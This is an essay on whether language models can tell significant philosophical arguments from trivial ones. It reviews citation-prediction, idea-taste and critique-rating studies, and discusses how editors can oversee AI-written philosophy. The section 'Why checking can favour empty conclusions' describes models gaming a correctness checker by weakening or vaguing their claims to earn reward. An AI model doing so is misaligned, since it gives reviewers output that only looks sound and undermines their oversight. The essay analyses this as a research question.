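In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao describes the stages a successful proof goes through. Someone finds it, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then accept it and use it in their own work, and eventually the result enters the textbooks, often with a better proof. AI has already sped up finding and verifying proofs in many cases. Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up, because it requires broad agreement among people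 who have thought about the result. If so, some evidence of a result's significance takes time to appear, no matter how quickly anyone can read the proof.

### Recognising what we could not have written

Perhaps judging significance never took as much effort as all this suggests. Many people who could not write a great novel can recognise one. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly claims that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to do philosophy at his level.

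If this is right, judging could come to take very little human effort. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems and developers use the grades to improve them, until the systems are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on. Graders would mark how well a system reasons, not whether they agree with it. If this worked, expert judgement would no longer be scarce, so Premise 5 would fail.

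The example of Parfit is less convincing than it looks, because most people who read him today already know that other philosophers admire his work. The biologists who rated papers from famous journals so generously show how much reputation can affect such judgments. A fairer test would mix unsigned pages by Parfit with unsigned pages by a competent but unknown philosopher and see whether readers could tell them apart. They might do well, but most of Hume's first readers missed the importance of the *Treatise* even with the whole book in front of them.

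Recognizing a significant argument can be easier than producing one and still take a lot of work. Suppose a philosopher takes six months to write a good paper and a colleague takes a week to judge it. Writing then takes about 26 times as long as judging. If an AI system learns to write equally good papers in an hour, the colleague still needs a week, so judging takes far longer than writing.

The ladder might solve this problem by making the judges faster as well, though Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that this is guaranteed to work. The ability to recognise good philosophy might stop exceeding the ability to produce it at some level, and an ideal Kantian might reason no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian. Judging significance raises another worry, because someone can show tremendous skill at chmess without producing anything significant. If the earliest graders overrate clever work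 on pointless puzzles, they may pass that bias on to every later generation. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for agreement between different systems, but agreement wouldn't reveal a bias that they had all inherited.

### Spotting duds and playing the averages

It may be easier to recognise a trivial argument than an important one. A single flaw can make an argument trivial for a given purpose, such as a conclusion that excludes nothing or that everyone already knew. To show that an argument is important, we have to rule out all such flaws and then find something good about it. Buzzard told Roytburg that when people get machines to ask mathematical questions, the results are all "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". That may no longer be so, but he could evidently tell that a question was boring without waiting ten years.

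Tao thinks journals could use AI to filter out papers with inadequate verification, missing credit to earlier work or incoherent writing, though he says passing such a filter is no substitute for acceptance by other mathematicians. A similar filter could look for empty conclusions and unanswered questions. Failing it wouldn't always be decisive, since the four quick tests would have rejected some very good arguments by Descartes, Goodman and Boole.

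Significance may also be predictable on average even when it is hard to predict in a single case, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A foundation that supports 500 projects could therefore benefit from forecasts that are only slightly better than chance, and some researchers are training language models to make them. The ecology journals that Paine and Fox studied seem to have had some ability to predict significance on average.

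This is a strong reply to the claim that significance is completely unpredictable. But it helps less in judging a single paper, and most forecasts are of citations, which even papers on chmess could attract.

### Arguments that change the judge

Wei Dai's essay suggests a deeper reason why judging might resist automation. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **Proposing** new ideas, arguments and objections.
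- **Evaluating** the ones we already have.
- **Updating** a hidden state, in response to past arguments, that changes how we do the other two.

The third part is easy to overlook. Someone who studies Gettier's cases learns that one definition of knowledge is wrong, but their standards also change, although they might struggle to say exactly how. Afterwards they may come up with different examples, and they will probably ask whether a lucky guess could satisfy any new definition.

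One could train a machine on the second part alone and have it search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai thinks this might work, but sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run. Those two parts are hard for a machine to learn because there are few examples of people proposing important new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state directly.

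This matters particularly for significance, because some of the most significant arguments change our standards. A machine that had learned perfectly how philosophers judged papers in 1950 might well have given high marks to a careful defence of the view that knowledge is justified true belief. It could have given low marks to Goodman's argument about "grue" emeralds. Its judgements would have been accurate by the standards of 1950, which Goodman's argument helped to replace.

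A commenter on Dai's essay proposes that we keep building better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether they agree with each other and with people who have had time to think carefully. Dai answers that the models could all fail on a class of problems that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would know to test for it.

Dai's answer seems right, but it applies to us too. Philosophers in 1950 hadn't thought to test their definitions against Gettier's cases, and nothing guaranteed that they would ever notice the problem. They noticed it because Gettier proposed the cases and others changed their minds. A machine that could propose such cases and change its mind in response might notice such problems too. So Dai's model gives us good reason to distrust a judge whose standards never change, but weaker reason to distrust machines in general.

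### Cheaper per paper, dearer in total

Facts outside the text can be easy to look up, and AI has already helped people understand at least one surprising result within days. So the strongest version of the original claim, that significance will always take a lot of work to judge because it isn't in the text, is wrong.

Making arguments easier to check doesn't by itself make their significance easier to judge. A judgement of significance may also need revising when the field changes, even though the proof does not. How much work the judging takes depends on how good machines become at it and how many correct arguments there are to judge.

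Even if machines take over checking, experts could end up with more work if the number of arguments grows. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a journal receives 100 papers a year, and that each takes an expert one day to check and another to judge for importance. That makes 200 days of work. If a machine does the checking, the total falls to 100 days. But if machines also make papers so easy to write that the journal receives 1,000, the total rises to 1,000 days, although each paper takes an expert half as long as before. A filter that safely removed 80% of the papers would bring the total back to 200 days.

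## Can language models tell an important idea from a trivial one?

A filter for unimportant papers would help only if it rarely rejected important ones. Several research groups have recently tested whether language models can recognise important ideas or come up with them. Most of these tests are in science, especially computer science, where researchers can count citations, track later work in the field, or ask a hundred experts. There is much less evidence about philosophy.

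### Guessing which paper gets cited more

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to train a model to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They treat significance as fruitfulness, defining a paper's impact as the total citations it is expected to receive over all future years.

Scientific Judge is a model trained to predict which of two papers was cited more. Its training used 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. The model was given their titles, abstracts and dates, and was rewarded for correct answers.

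In the tests, a model scored a point only if it chose the right paper whichever one came first. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score 25%. These are some of the results, including two versions of Scientific Judge built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Papers through 2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 50.2% | 47.1% |
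| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training | 81.6% | |

The larger model did just as well on papers that appeared after its training data ended, so it had learned something more general than which old papers were famous. But GPT-5.4 did nearly as well without any special training.

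These scores look much better than those of the editors at *The BMJ*, but the editors had a harder task. They had to sort papers that were all good enough for the same journal into four categories. Choosing between two papers is easier when one has far more citations.

The test also covers a much shorter period than the definition of impact does. A paper from 2025 had at most about two years to collect citations. A model could predict those citations perfectly and still miss work like Boole's algebra, which was applied to electrical circuits about 90 years later.

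Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads about a paper and proposes a follow-up. It writes several ideas, Scientific Judge compares each one with all the others, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After training, the model's proposals beat those of untrained models in comparisons of potential impact. This shows that it learned to write ideas that look promising to a judge, but nobody had yet carried out the ideas and counted the citations.

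### What a field does next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models would choose the same research as people. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. On this measure, a model has good taste if it proposes research that the community goes on to do.

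They compared the references and ideas of proposals and papers. If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 works and have 10 in common, they cite 50 different works in total, so their references are 20% similar. To compare ideas, another model checked whether the two shared a type of contribution, a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan.

Rarer matches counted for more. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with a similar 2026 paper, but only 4% shared an approach. A match on the problem was therefore worth about 1.8 points and a match on the approach about 4.6. (This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formula for information, −log₂ of the probability.)

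Researchers don't match one another very closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the similarity among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the models reached about 26% of this level for references and 18% for ideas. They were much better at finding the problems researchers worked on than the approaches researchers took.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Someone writing in August 2026 could respond to a March paper that the models couldn't see. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026. A proposal that matches no paper could also be a good idea that nobody has had yet.

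To test that last possibility, eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match on the other side. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Quality | 2026 papers | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
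| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals that matched no paper were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The reviewers did think these proposals were less likely to succeed, but they gave them almost the same contribution scores as the matched proposals. Contribution is the score closest to significance, so matching a paper seems to be a better sign of whether an idea would work than of how much it would matter.

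Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest, which makes matching look even less reliable.

The review wasn't perfectly blind, because reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI. They may have marked some down for this reason, though they also suspected 39% of the human papers.

### Six thousand comparisons

Another way to find out which ideas are significant is to ask experts. For *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared more than 6,000 pairs of research proposals written by AI systems. On each topic, all the systems had worked from the same literature. The experts didn't know which systems had written the proposals. They chose the better proposal in each pair for novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. In this study, then, one proposal is more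 significant than another if an expert in the area judges it to be.

Fourteen models then judged the same pairs. This table shows how often they agreed with the experts, with half credit when the experts called a tie:

| Quality | Random guessing | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Novelty | 51.3% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Significance | 51.9% | 56.3% | 65.7% |
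| Feasibility | 51.7% | 54.9% | 64.6% |

Every model did better than guessing, but Chen and colleagues conclude that none could reliably stand in for the experts. That seems right, although no judge could have scored close to 100%, because the experts often disagreed with each other. When two or more experts judged the same pair, they agreed about significance only 56.5% of the time. We can't compare this directly with the best model's 65.7%, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

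Writing good proposals and judging them also turned out to be different skills. GPT-5.1 wrote the proposals that experts rated most significant, but it came twelfth out of fourteen at judging significance.

It is less clear whether the experts judged significance separately from the other qualities. Their choices produced almost the same ranking of the AI systems for all five qualities, with correlations above 0.95. Systems that are good at one may be good at all of them, or the experts may have formed one general impression and based all five judgments on it. They also slightly favoured longer proposals.

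Ideas that experts rate highly may not work in practice. Zhong and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models' ideas lost some of their advantage in expert ratings once researchers carried them out. They also cite 2026 studies in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound.

Some researchers already rely on language models to judge significance. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models compare proposals on significance and four other qualities, to show that their system for generating ideas beat three others. Two researchers checked the results on ten topics. They and the models chose opposite winners in at most 10% of comparisons, but gave exactly the same verdict in only about 64%, mostly because one side often called a tie. This is encouraging, but the check was very small.

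### Correct objections and important ones

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing in philosophy to these experiments. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. Six people rated the critiques, though Cooper did about two-thirds of the rating.

Cooper and colleagues think evaluating an argument is easier than settling the debate it belongs to. We may not know whether utilitarianism is true, but we can often tell whether an objection attacks something central to it. So the raters scored each critique on several separate qualities, from 0 to 1. Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the original text, strength is how well the attack succeeds, and correctness is how true the critique's claims are. They also scored clarity, irrelevant material,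 whether the critique kept to one issue, and overall quality.

One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is mistaken because we can report someone's moral belief without making a moral claim ourselves. A better critic says that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, since it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.

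Another text praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critic points out that voters still have to think about strategy. Suppose Alice likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, because a vote for B could help B beat A.

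The raters gave these scores:

| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first premise contains an "ought" | 1.00 | 0–0.10 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.05 |
| The second premise hides an "ought" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Approval voting requires strategy | 0.33–0.50 | 0.55–0.94 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.27–0.35 |

The critique of approval voting is almost entirely correct, but it got a low overall score because voting without strategy is only one of several advantages the text mentions. So the dataset separates correctness from one kind of importance. It separates centrality from strength less clearly, because raters often couldn't say whether a critique was a weak attack on a central point or a strong attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using only the product of the two scores.

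Centrality also measures only how much a point matters to the text being criticized. A critique that refuted the main theorem of a paper on chmess could score 1.00 for centrality, strength and correctness.

Four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them, to test how far raters agree. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. On a combined measure, their scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussions and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.17. In one case, the raters largely agreed about how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. They were a small group who worked together, though, so philosophers from other traditions might have agreed less.

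Most of their disagreements were about how to interpret a text, but some were about whether a correct critique was trivial. In those cases, they disagreed about whether the critique was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the original view would already know the point and have allowed for it.

Cooper and colleagues also tested how well about 40 models could rank critiques of the same text. If a human gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model preferred the worse one, its error was 0.7. Getting 0.45 and 0.43 the wrong way round cost only 0.02. These were some of the average errors:

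| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

Stronger models generally did better, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so there is some reason to expect improvement. But even good models could make basic mistakes. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument an overall score of 0.9. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, perhaps because their reasoning training had focused on mathematics and coding.

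A model might also do well on this dataset by recognising style instead of judging how strong the critiques are. The long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote were almost always strong, while critiques by models were disproportionately weak, so telling the two styles apart would be enough to get many comparisons right.

### A contest for machines

A competition may soon provide evidence about whether AI can produce good philosophy. Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) offers $11,000 in prizes for philosophical essays written mainly by AI, including $5,000 for creative methods. Entrants could submit up to three essays by 31 October, each with a report on how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

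If the judges find an essay important, this will show that AI can write significant philosophy with some human guidance, but not that it can recognise significant philosophy, because people may have picked the best of a hundred drafts. The competition could easily test recognition too if someone asked several models to rank the entries before the winners are announced.

Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says there are no well-documented cases so far of AI solving a philosophical problem, and that models tend to dwell on minor technical points instead of offering new insights. He is still optimistic, because philosophical questions often depend on work in several areas, and AI systems could search all of it for counterexamples. Such a search could produce important refutations, but also thousands of objections that are correct and trivial.

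*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that develops arguments, examines objections and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalised. Its developers hope it will supply philosophical judgement "of exceptional depth and quality" quickly enough to inform important decisions. Lean can help with the quality of the reasoning, but it can't check for depth.

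Philosophers' own standards may shift as language models improve. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As they came to credit AI with greater formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

If experts' standards change, a model's marks could fall even if its work stays the same. One could call the change unfair, but the experts might have learned something from seeing arguments that were competent and still not worth much.

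### Rewarded or important?

Citations, researchers' later choices and experts' preferences are all proxies for significance. Each could mislead a model in its own way:

| Proxy | What it could overrate | What it could underrate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A paper on a fashionable puzzle | Work that people recognise only decades later |
| What researchers do next | The obvious next step | A good idea that nobody else has had |
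| Experts' preferences | A long, detailed proposal | An argument that challenges the experts' standards |
| Centrality to a text | A decisive objection to a pointless paper | A remark that raises a better question |

Suppose Tong and colleagues trained their model on papers about chmess. It might well learn to predict which papers chmess experts would cite, and its accuracy could be as high as 83%. We still could not tell from its score that none of the papers mattered.

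A published example of the model's reasoning shows how hard it can be to tell what a model has learned. The model correctly predicted that a paper on a method for training AI models would get more citations than one on producing training data. Part of its reasoning was that training methods stay useful for longer in a field where ways of producing data change quickly. That is a sensible reason to think the paper is more important. But the reasoning also included "citation momentum", which would be just as relevant to a paper on a trivial topic such as chmess.

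A more selective count might work better for philosophy. *New Philosophy Journal Rankings by Citations in SEP in IEP* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a ranking by Tadeusz Ciecierski that counts how many entries in two online encyclopedias of philosophy cite each journal's papers. Encyclopedia authors write partly for people new to a topic, so they have some reason to leave out minor replies to replies. But the ranking excludes books, and new work may wait years for a citation. Ciecierski says citations are not a complete measure of scholarly value.

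### Where people get their taste

A defender of these methods can reply that people learn taste from the same signals. Philosophy students learn what is important from what their teachers praise, what journals publish and what other philosophers cite. If these signals can give a student good taste, it is unclear why they couldn't do the same for a model. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume, who thought a standard of taste could come from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

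This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning from proxies can never produce good judgement. But citation counts aren't quite the joint verdict of qualified judges, since some people cite a paper to please a referee or to refute it. Dennett also worries about students who learn only from what their field rewards, and a model that learns the same way could end up with the taste of a successful chmess expert.

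People have other ways to learn what matters. A student may read a celebrated paper and find that it doesn't help with the question that brought them to philosophy. They may apply its central distinction elsewhere and discover that it works only on the author's examples. They can then decide that the field overrates the paper.

A model could learn from similar experiences. For example, its developers could reward it for choosing arguments that later help people answer questions outside the arguments' original field. This would still be a proxy for importance, but chmess papers would score badly on it. So the problem with the current experiments may be that models learn from so few kinds of signals, more than that they learn from signals at all.

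### Trying it on philosophy

In science, we have good evidence that models can predict which papers get more citations and agree with experts' preferences more often than chance. In philosophy, the evidence covers only how well models rate critiques of short texts. None of these studies tested whether a model could tell which of several correct philosophical arguments are important.

Famous papers would make a poor test, because a model that rates Gettier's paper highly may only be repeating praise from its training data. New papers avoid this problem, but we might have to wait decades to find out which of them mattered.

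We could test part of the ability sooner by giving a model two versions of a new argument, matched for length and style, with one small change that makes one of them trivial. For example, one version might conclude that a person can survive the loss of all their memories, and the other that such a person survives "in some sense". Philosophers would first check that both versions were correct, that the stronger conclusion would matter to someone working on personal identity, and that everyone already accepted the weaker one. A model that gave both versions the same mark would have missed the difference.

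## What does this mean for overseeing AI that writes philosophy?

Editors and referees already have to judge AI-written philosophy, but they have no reliable way to tell which of it matters. Most of their evidence is about how much of it there is, which doesn't show whether it is trivial.

### How much there is

The best estimate of how much published philosophy contains AI text comes from Max Noichl's *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026). Noichl ran an AI detector called MELD on 11,954 papers from 2021 to 2026 and found signs of AI text in about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026.

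Noichl's 12% estimate covers text that passed through an AI model in any form, since detectors struggle to tell full generation from editing or translation. He set the threshold of his detector, MELD, so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the material from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predates ChatGPT. If the error rate is the same now, false positives account for only about one of the twelve percentage points. But he suspects that MELD does less well with the newest models, so the true figure could also be higher. He also warns that the estimate depends on the choice of detector and threshold (Daily Nous, *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?*, 2026).

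Submissions are rising too. According to Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, journals in all fields that use the ScholarOne submission system received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, says in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that some authors now send two or three full-length manuscripts a week, on a wide range of topics.

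Authors have an incentive to do this even if AI makes their papers worse. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* reports that submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared, while quality has fallen. *Time for Slow Philosophy* discusses the same study. Papers that a detector rated as more than 70% AI-generated were a third as likely as others to get an invitation to revise and resubmit, but 3.2% still got one. So an author who can write more than three times as many papers with AI will probably get more invitations.

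### How much of it is trivial

The evidence about triviality is much thinner. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, described about a dozen suspected AI papers in a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026). Only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Others set up formal machinery that was never used, or left out promised arguments. Daniel Greco, who also edits and referees, said the papers he suspected tend to "go on for pages saying very little".

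These are the faults we would expect in trivial work. But both editors were describing papers they had recognised as AI-written, and they may have recognised those papers because they were bad. They could have read good AI-written papers without realising that AI wrote them. Easwaran also said that these papers often contain an interesting idea that he would like somebody to develop properly.

Other complaints are about errors. In Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, Schuklenk recalls a batch of machine-generated submissions in which "nothing made much sense". A correctness check should catch those submissions.

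In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" of a PhD student. His aim, quoted in *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre 2026), was to "discover new, important truths". The case shows that AI can write most of a paper that a respected journal will publish, though the editors treated it partly as an experiment. It is weak evidence that AI can find an important thesis, because Goldstein chose this one.

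Later that month the journal banned AI-authored work. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the new policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar made public. According to the policy, journals exist partly to identify talented researchers. That would be a reason to ban AI-written papers even if they were all brilliant.

Lazar has since launched an annual volume and conference on the philosophy of AI. In his announcement, which appears in *New* (Weinberg 2026), he writes that AI systems can now "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", or produce one from a single prompt. He adds that philosophical progress is more than the accumulation of true claims. His remark doesn't show how many such papers are trivial, but it does explain why editors can no longer take a competent-looking paper as a sign that somebody probably spent weeks thinking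 about it.

### Why checking can favour empty conclusions

Training could make AI-written philosophy emptier even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a checker finds no mistake in its argument. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing (an invented figure), a paper with ten independent claims passes about 35% of the time and a paper with one claim passes 90% of the time, so the model gets more than twice the reward, on average, for making one claim instead of ten. Training would also favour making claims vaguer if, for example, adding "in some sense" raised a claim's chance of passing to 99%.

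The same thing can happen without training if someone generates a thousand arguments and keeps those in which a checker finds no fault. As Popper pointed out, claims that rule out less are more likely to be true, so arguments for them will be overrepresented among those kept.

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by choosing the theorem in advance. A model that has to prove a particular statement in Lean can't earn its reward by proving a weaker one. But philosophers often settle on a conclusion while they write, and a model with the same freedom can keep weakening its conclusion until nobody objects.

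There is little direct evidence that this has happened. In the closest experiment, Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had one copy of a language model attack a definition with counterexamples and another repair it, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. The definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate. Such definitions aren't necessarily empty, since one with nine exceptions may still rule out a great deal. But the result shows that revising an analysis to survive more objections need not improve it. Many of the counterexamples were invalid, and a model acting as judge accepted about twice as many of them as human experts did.

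A different reward could have the opposite effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it preferred. According to the paper's full title, this made models "decisive but pliable". The model judged each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. This removes bias from the order of the answers, but it would not detect a judge that always preferred the emptier argument.

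Cooper and colleagues suggest that safety training could also lead to safe conclusions by making models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers often need to do.

### Three arguments in a thousand

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 arguments, of which 300 pass a correctness check and 3 of those matter. We then apply a filter for significance that keeps 80% of the arguments that matter and 10% of the rest. These numbers are all invented, and the table shows averages:

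| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the correctness check | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Kept by the filter | 2.4 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Rejected by the filter | 0.6 | 267.3 | 267.9 |

A reader now has about 32 arguments to read instead of 300, and 2 or 3 of them will usually matter. This is much better than picking 32 at random, which would give only a 29% chance of including even one that matters. But there is almost an even chance that the filter has discarded at least one of the three that matter.

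The loss would be hard to notice. Someone who read 30 of the rejected arguments would have only about a 7% chance of finding one that mattered. A better check is to mix in some unpublished arguments that philosophers already consider important and count how many the filter keeps. Even then, we would learn only how the filter treats the kinds of importance that philosophers already recognise.

The hypothetical filter may also be unrealistically accurate. It would pick an argument that matters over one that doesn't about 85% of the time, counting each tie as half a correct choice. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested on research proposals was much worse at judging significance, though many of those pairs of proposals were probably closer in quality.

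The 700 arguments that failed the first check may also include some significant ones. A strict correctness check would have removed much of David Lewis's work before anyone judged its significance.

### What a record of the reasoning can reveal

Reviewers could do more if AI systems showed the structure of their arguments. Pensatura, a prototype by Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, aims to do this. As Clay describes it, each argument in its record includes its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections. The record also keeps rival interpretations of a source and separates what an author argued from later improvements.

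One of Clay's examples is a laboratory deciding how much authority to give an AI research system that helped design its own tests. Suppose the laboratory asks whether to let the system run experiments without a person's approval. We can then ask whether the record would expose each of the four ways a correct argument can be useless.

The conclusion in the record might be that the laboratory should give the system as much authority as the evidence warrants. This is empty, because no sensible person would deny it and it leaves every option open. A reviewer could notice this by comparing the conclusion with the rival answers in the record. Lean would not help, since it can verify an empty conclusion as easily as any other.

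The record could be very useful for detecting arguments that beg the question. For example, an argument might rely on the premise that the tests are sound, when the evidence for that premise is the system's own analysis and the reason to trust the analysis is that the system passed the tests. If the record states all these grounds, a program can trace them and find the loop. It would be harder to find a premise that has separate grounds on paper but that no one who doubts the conclusion would accept.

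The answer in the record might be to the wrong question. For example, the laboratory might have worried that the system would hide its mistakes, but the record shows that the system makes fewer mistakes than the laboratory's researchers. Keeping the question next to the answer makes the mismatch easier to spot, but somebody still has to notice it.

Clay's best protection against pointless questions is to start from decisions that people face, so that somebody outside philosophy wants the answer. The system could still pursue side questions that don't matter, such as how many senses the word "delegate" has. Deleting an argument and checking whether the overall answer changes would expose such side questions, but it wouldn't show whether the original question was worth asking. Starting from decisions would also miss questions like Turing's, which no decision-maker at the time would have thought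 to ask.

The amount of material is another problem. Clay reports that Pensatura uses about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. If this were all ordinary prose, a person reading without a break would need about eleven years to read one day's tokens. Most of it presumably never reaches the record, but reviewers will probably still see only what other programs select for them.

Clay is asking philosophers to help define what would count as success. Justin Weinberg, who introduces Clay's post, doubts the project's view of philosophy as a source of answers. His doubt is relevant to judging significance because an argument can matter because of the question it raises, as Goodman's argument about "grue" emeralds did.

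### Searching for counterexamples

Strohmaier is more hopeful about AI-driven philosophy. He imagines AI systems translating large numbers of published theories into formal language and using other tools to search for counterexamples, so his optimism doesn't depend on their writing well. He thinks decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics are among the most promising areas, because a program can often verify the results.

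This plan partly avoids the pressure towards empty conclusions, because the target is a published theory, and a system can't refute it by claiming less. If people hold the theory, a refutation also gives them a reason to change their minds.

Many of the objections could still be minor, such as a counterexample that exploits a careless phrase the theory's author could fix with one word. We could rank counterexamples by how much of a theory its defenders would have to give up. Gettier's cases would rank high, since small additions to the old definition of knowledge don't deal with them.

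Strohmaier also expects results to improve as people spend more on computing, because there are always more counterexamples to consider. Drucker and Mahowald found that repeated rounds of attack and repair soon stopped helping. Formal tools might do better, since they would rule out invalid counterexamples. But money spent on finding further objections is wasted if only the first few matter, and Strohmaier gives no reason to think that important objections will keep turning up at the same rate.

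### What a reviewer can ask for

If reviewers can't read everything, they need a way to decide what deserves their time. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests using authorship, arguing in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that when an expert has written a text, that is some evidence that the view is worth thinking about. Schuklenk replies, in effect, that editors can't verify who wrote a paper and should judge the work. Both have a point. Authorship is useful evidence when we know it, as with an email from a colleague, but it doesn't help someone overseeing an AI system, because all the work comes from the same source.

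A reviewer can instead require every argument to come with three short statements: the question it answers, the view that would have to change if it is right, and the nearest result that people already know. Here are some possible responses for an invented paper on promises and memory loss:

| Demand | Filler | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "This paper explores the complex relationship between memory and obligation." | "Does a promise still bind someone who has lost all memory of her earlier life? I argue that it does." |
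| The view that would have to change | "This challenges deep-seated assumptions about the self." | "Anyone who thinks that obligations end when memory does would have to give that up." |
| The nearest known result | "This topic has not had the attention it deserves." | "Earlier arguments cover people who forget a single promise. They rely on the person's other memories, so they don't apply here." |

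The answers in the last column are better because a reviewer can find out whether they are true. But a language model can easily write specific sentences too, so each answer needs a different check.

A model can write the argument first and then tailor the question to whatever the argument proves. To prevent this, the reviewer can choose the question beforehand and write down the main rival answers.

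An argument may call for changing a view that nobody holds. The reviewer can ask for a passage in which somebody defends that view, then read it in context. The passage may not exist. For example, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article after critics found that it cited works they called "bibliographic fictions".

A model can make a small step look large by comparing its argument with a distant result instead of the nearest known one. The reviewer should search for a closer result and ask for one consequence of the new argument that the known result doesn't have. Which known result is nearest can also change over time.

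These checks could take an expert an hour, while a model can write filler in seconds. And if developers reward models for satisfying reviewers, the models will get better at writing filler that passes review. Limiting how much each author or system may submit would therefore help. *Time for Slow Philosophy* revives a 2015 proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Whiting, under which tenure committees would read only the three to five articles, or the one book, that a candidate considers their best work.

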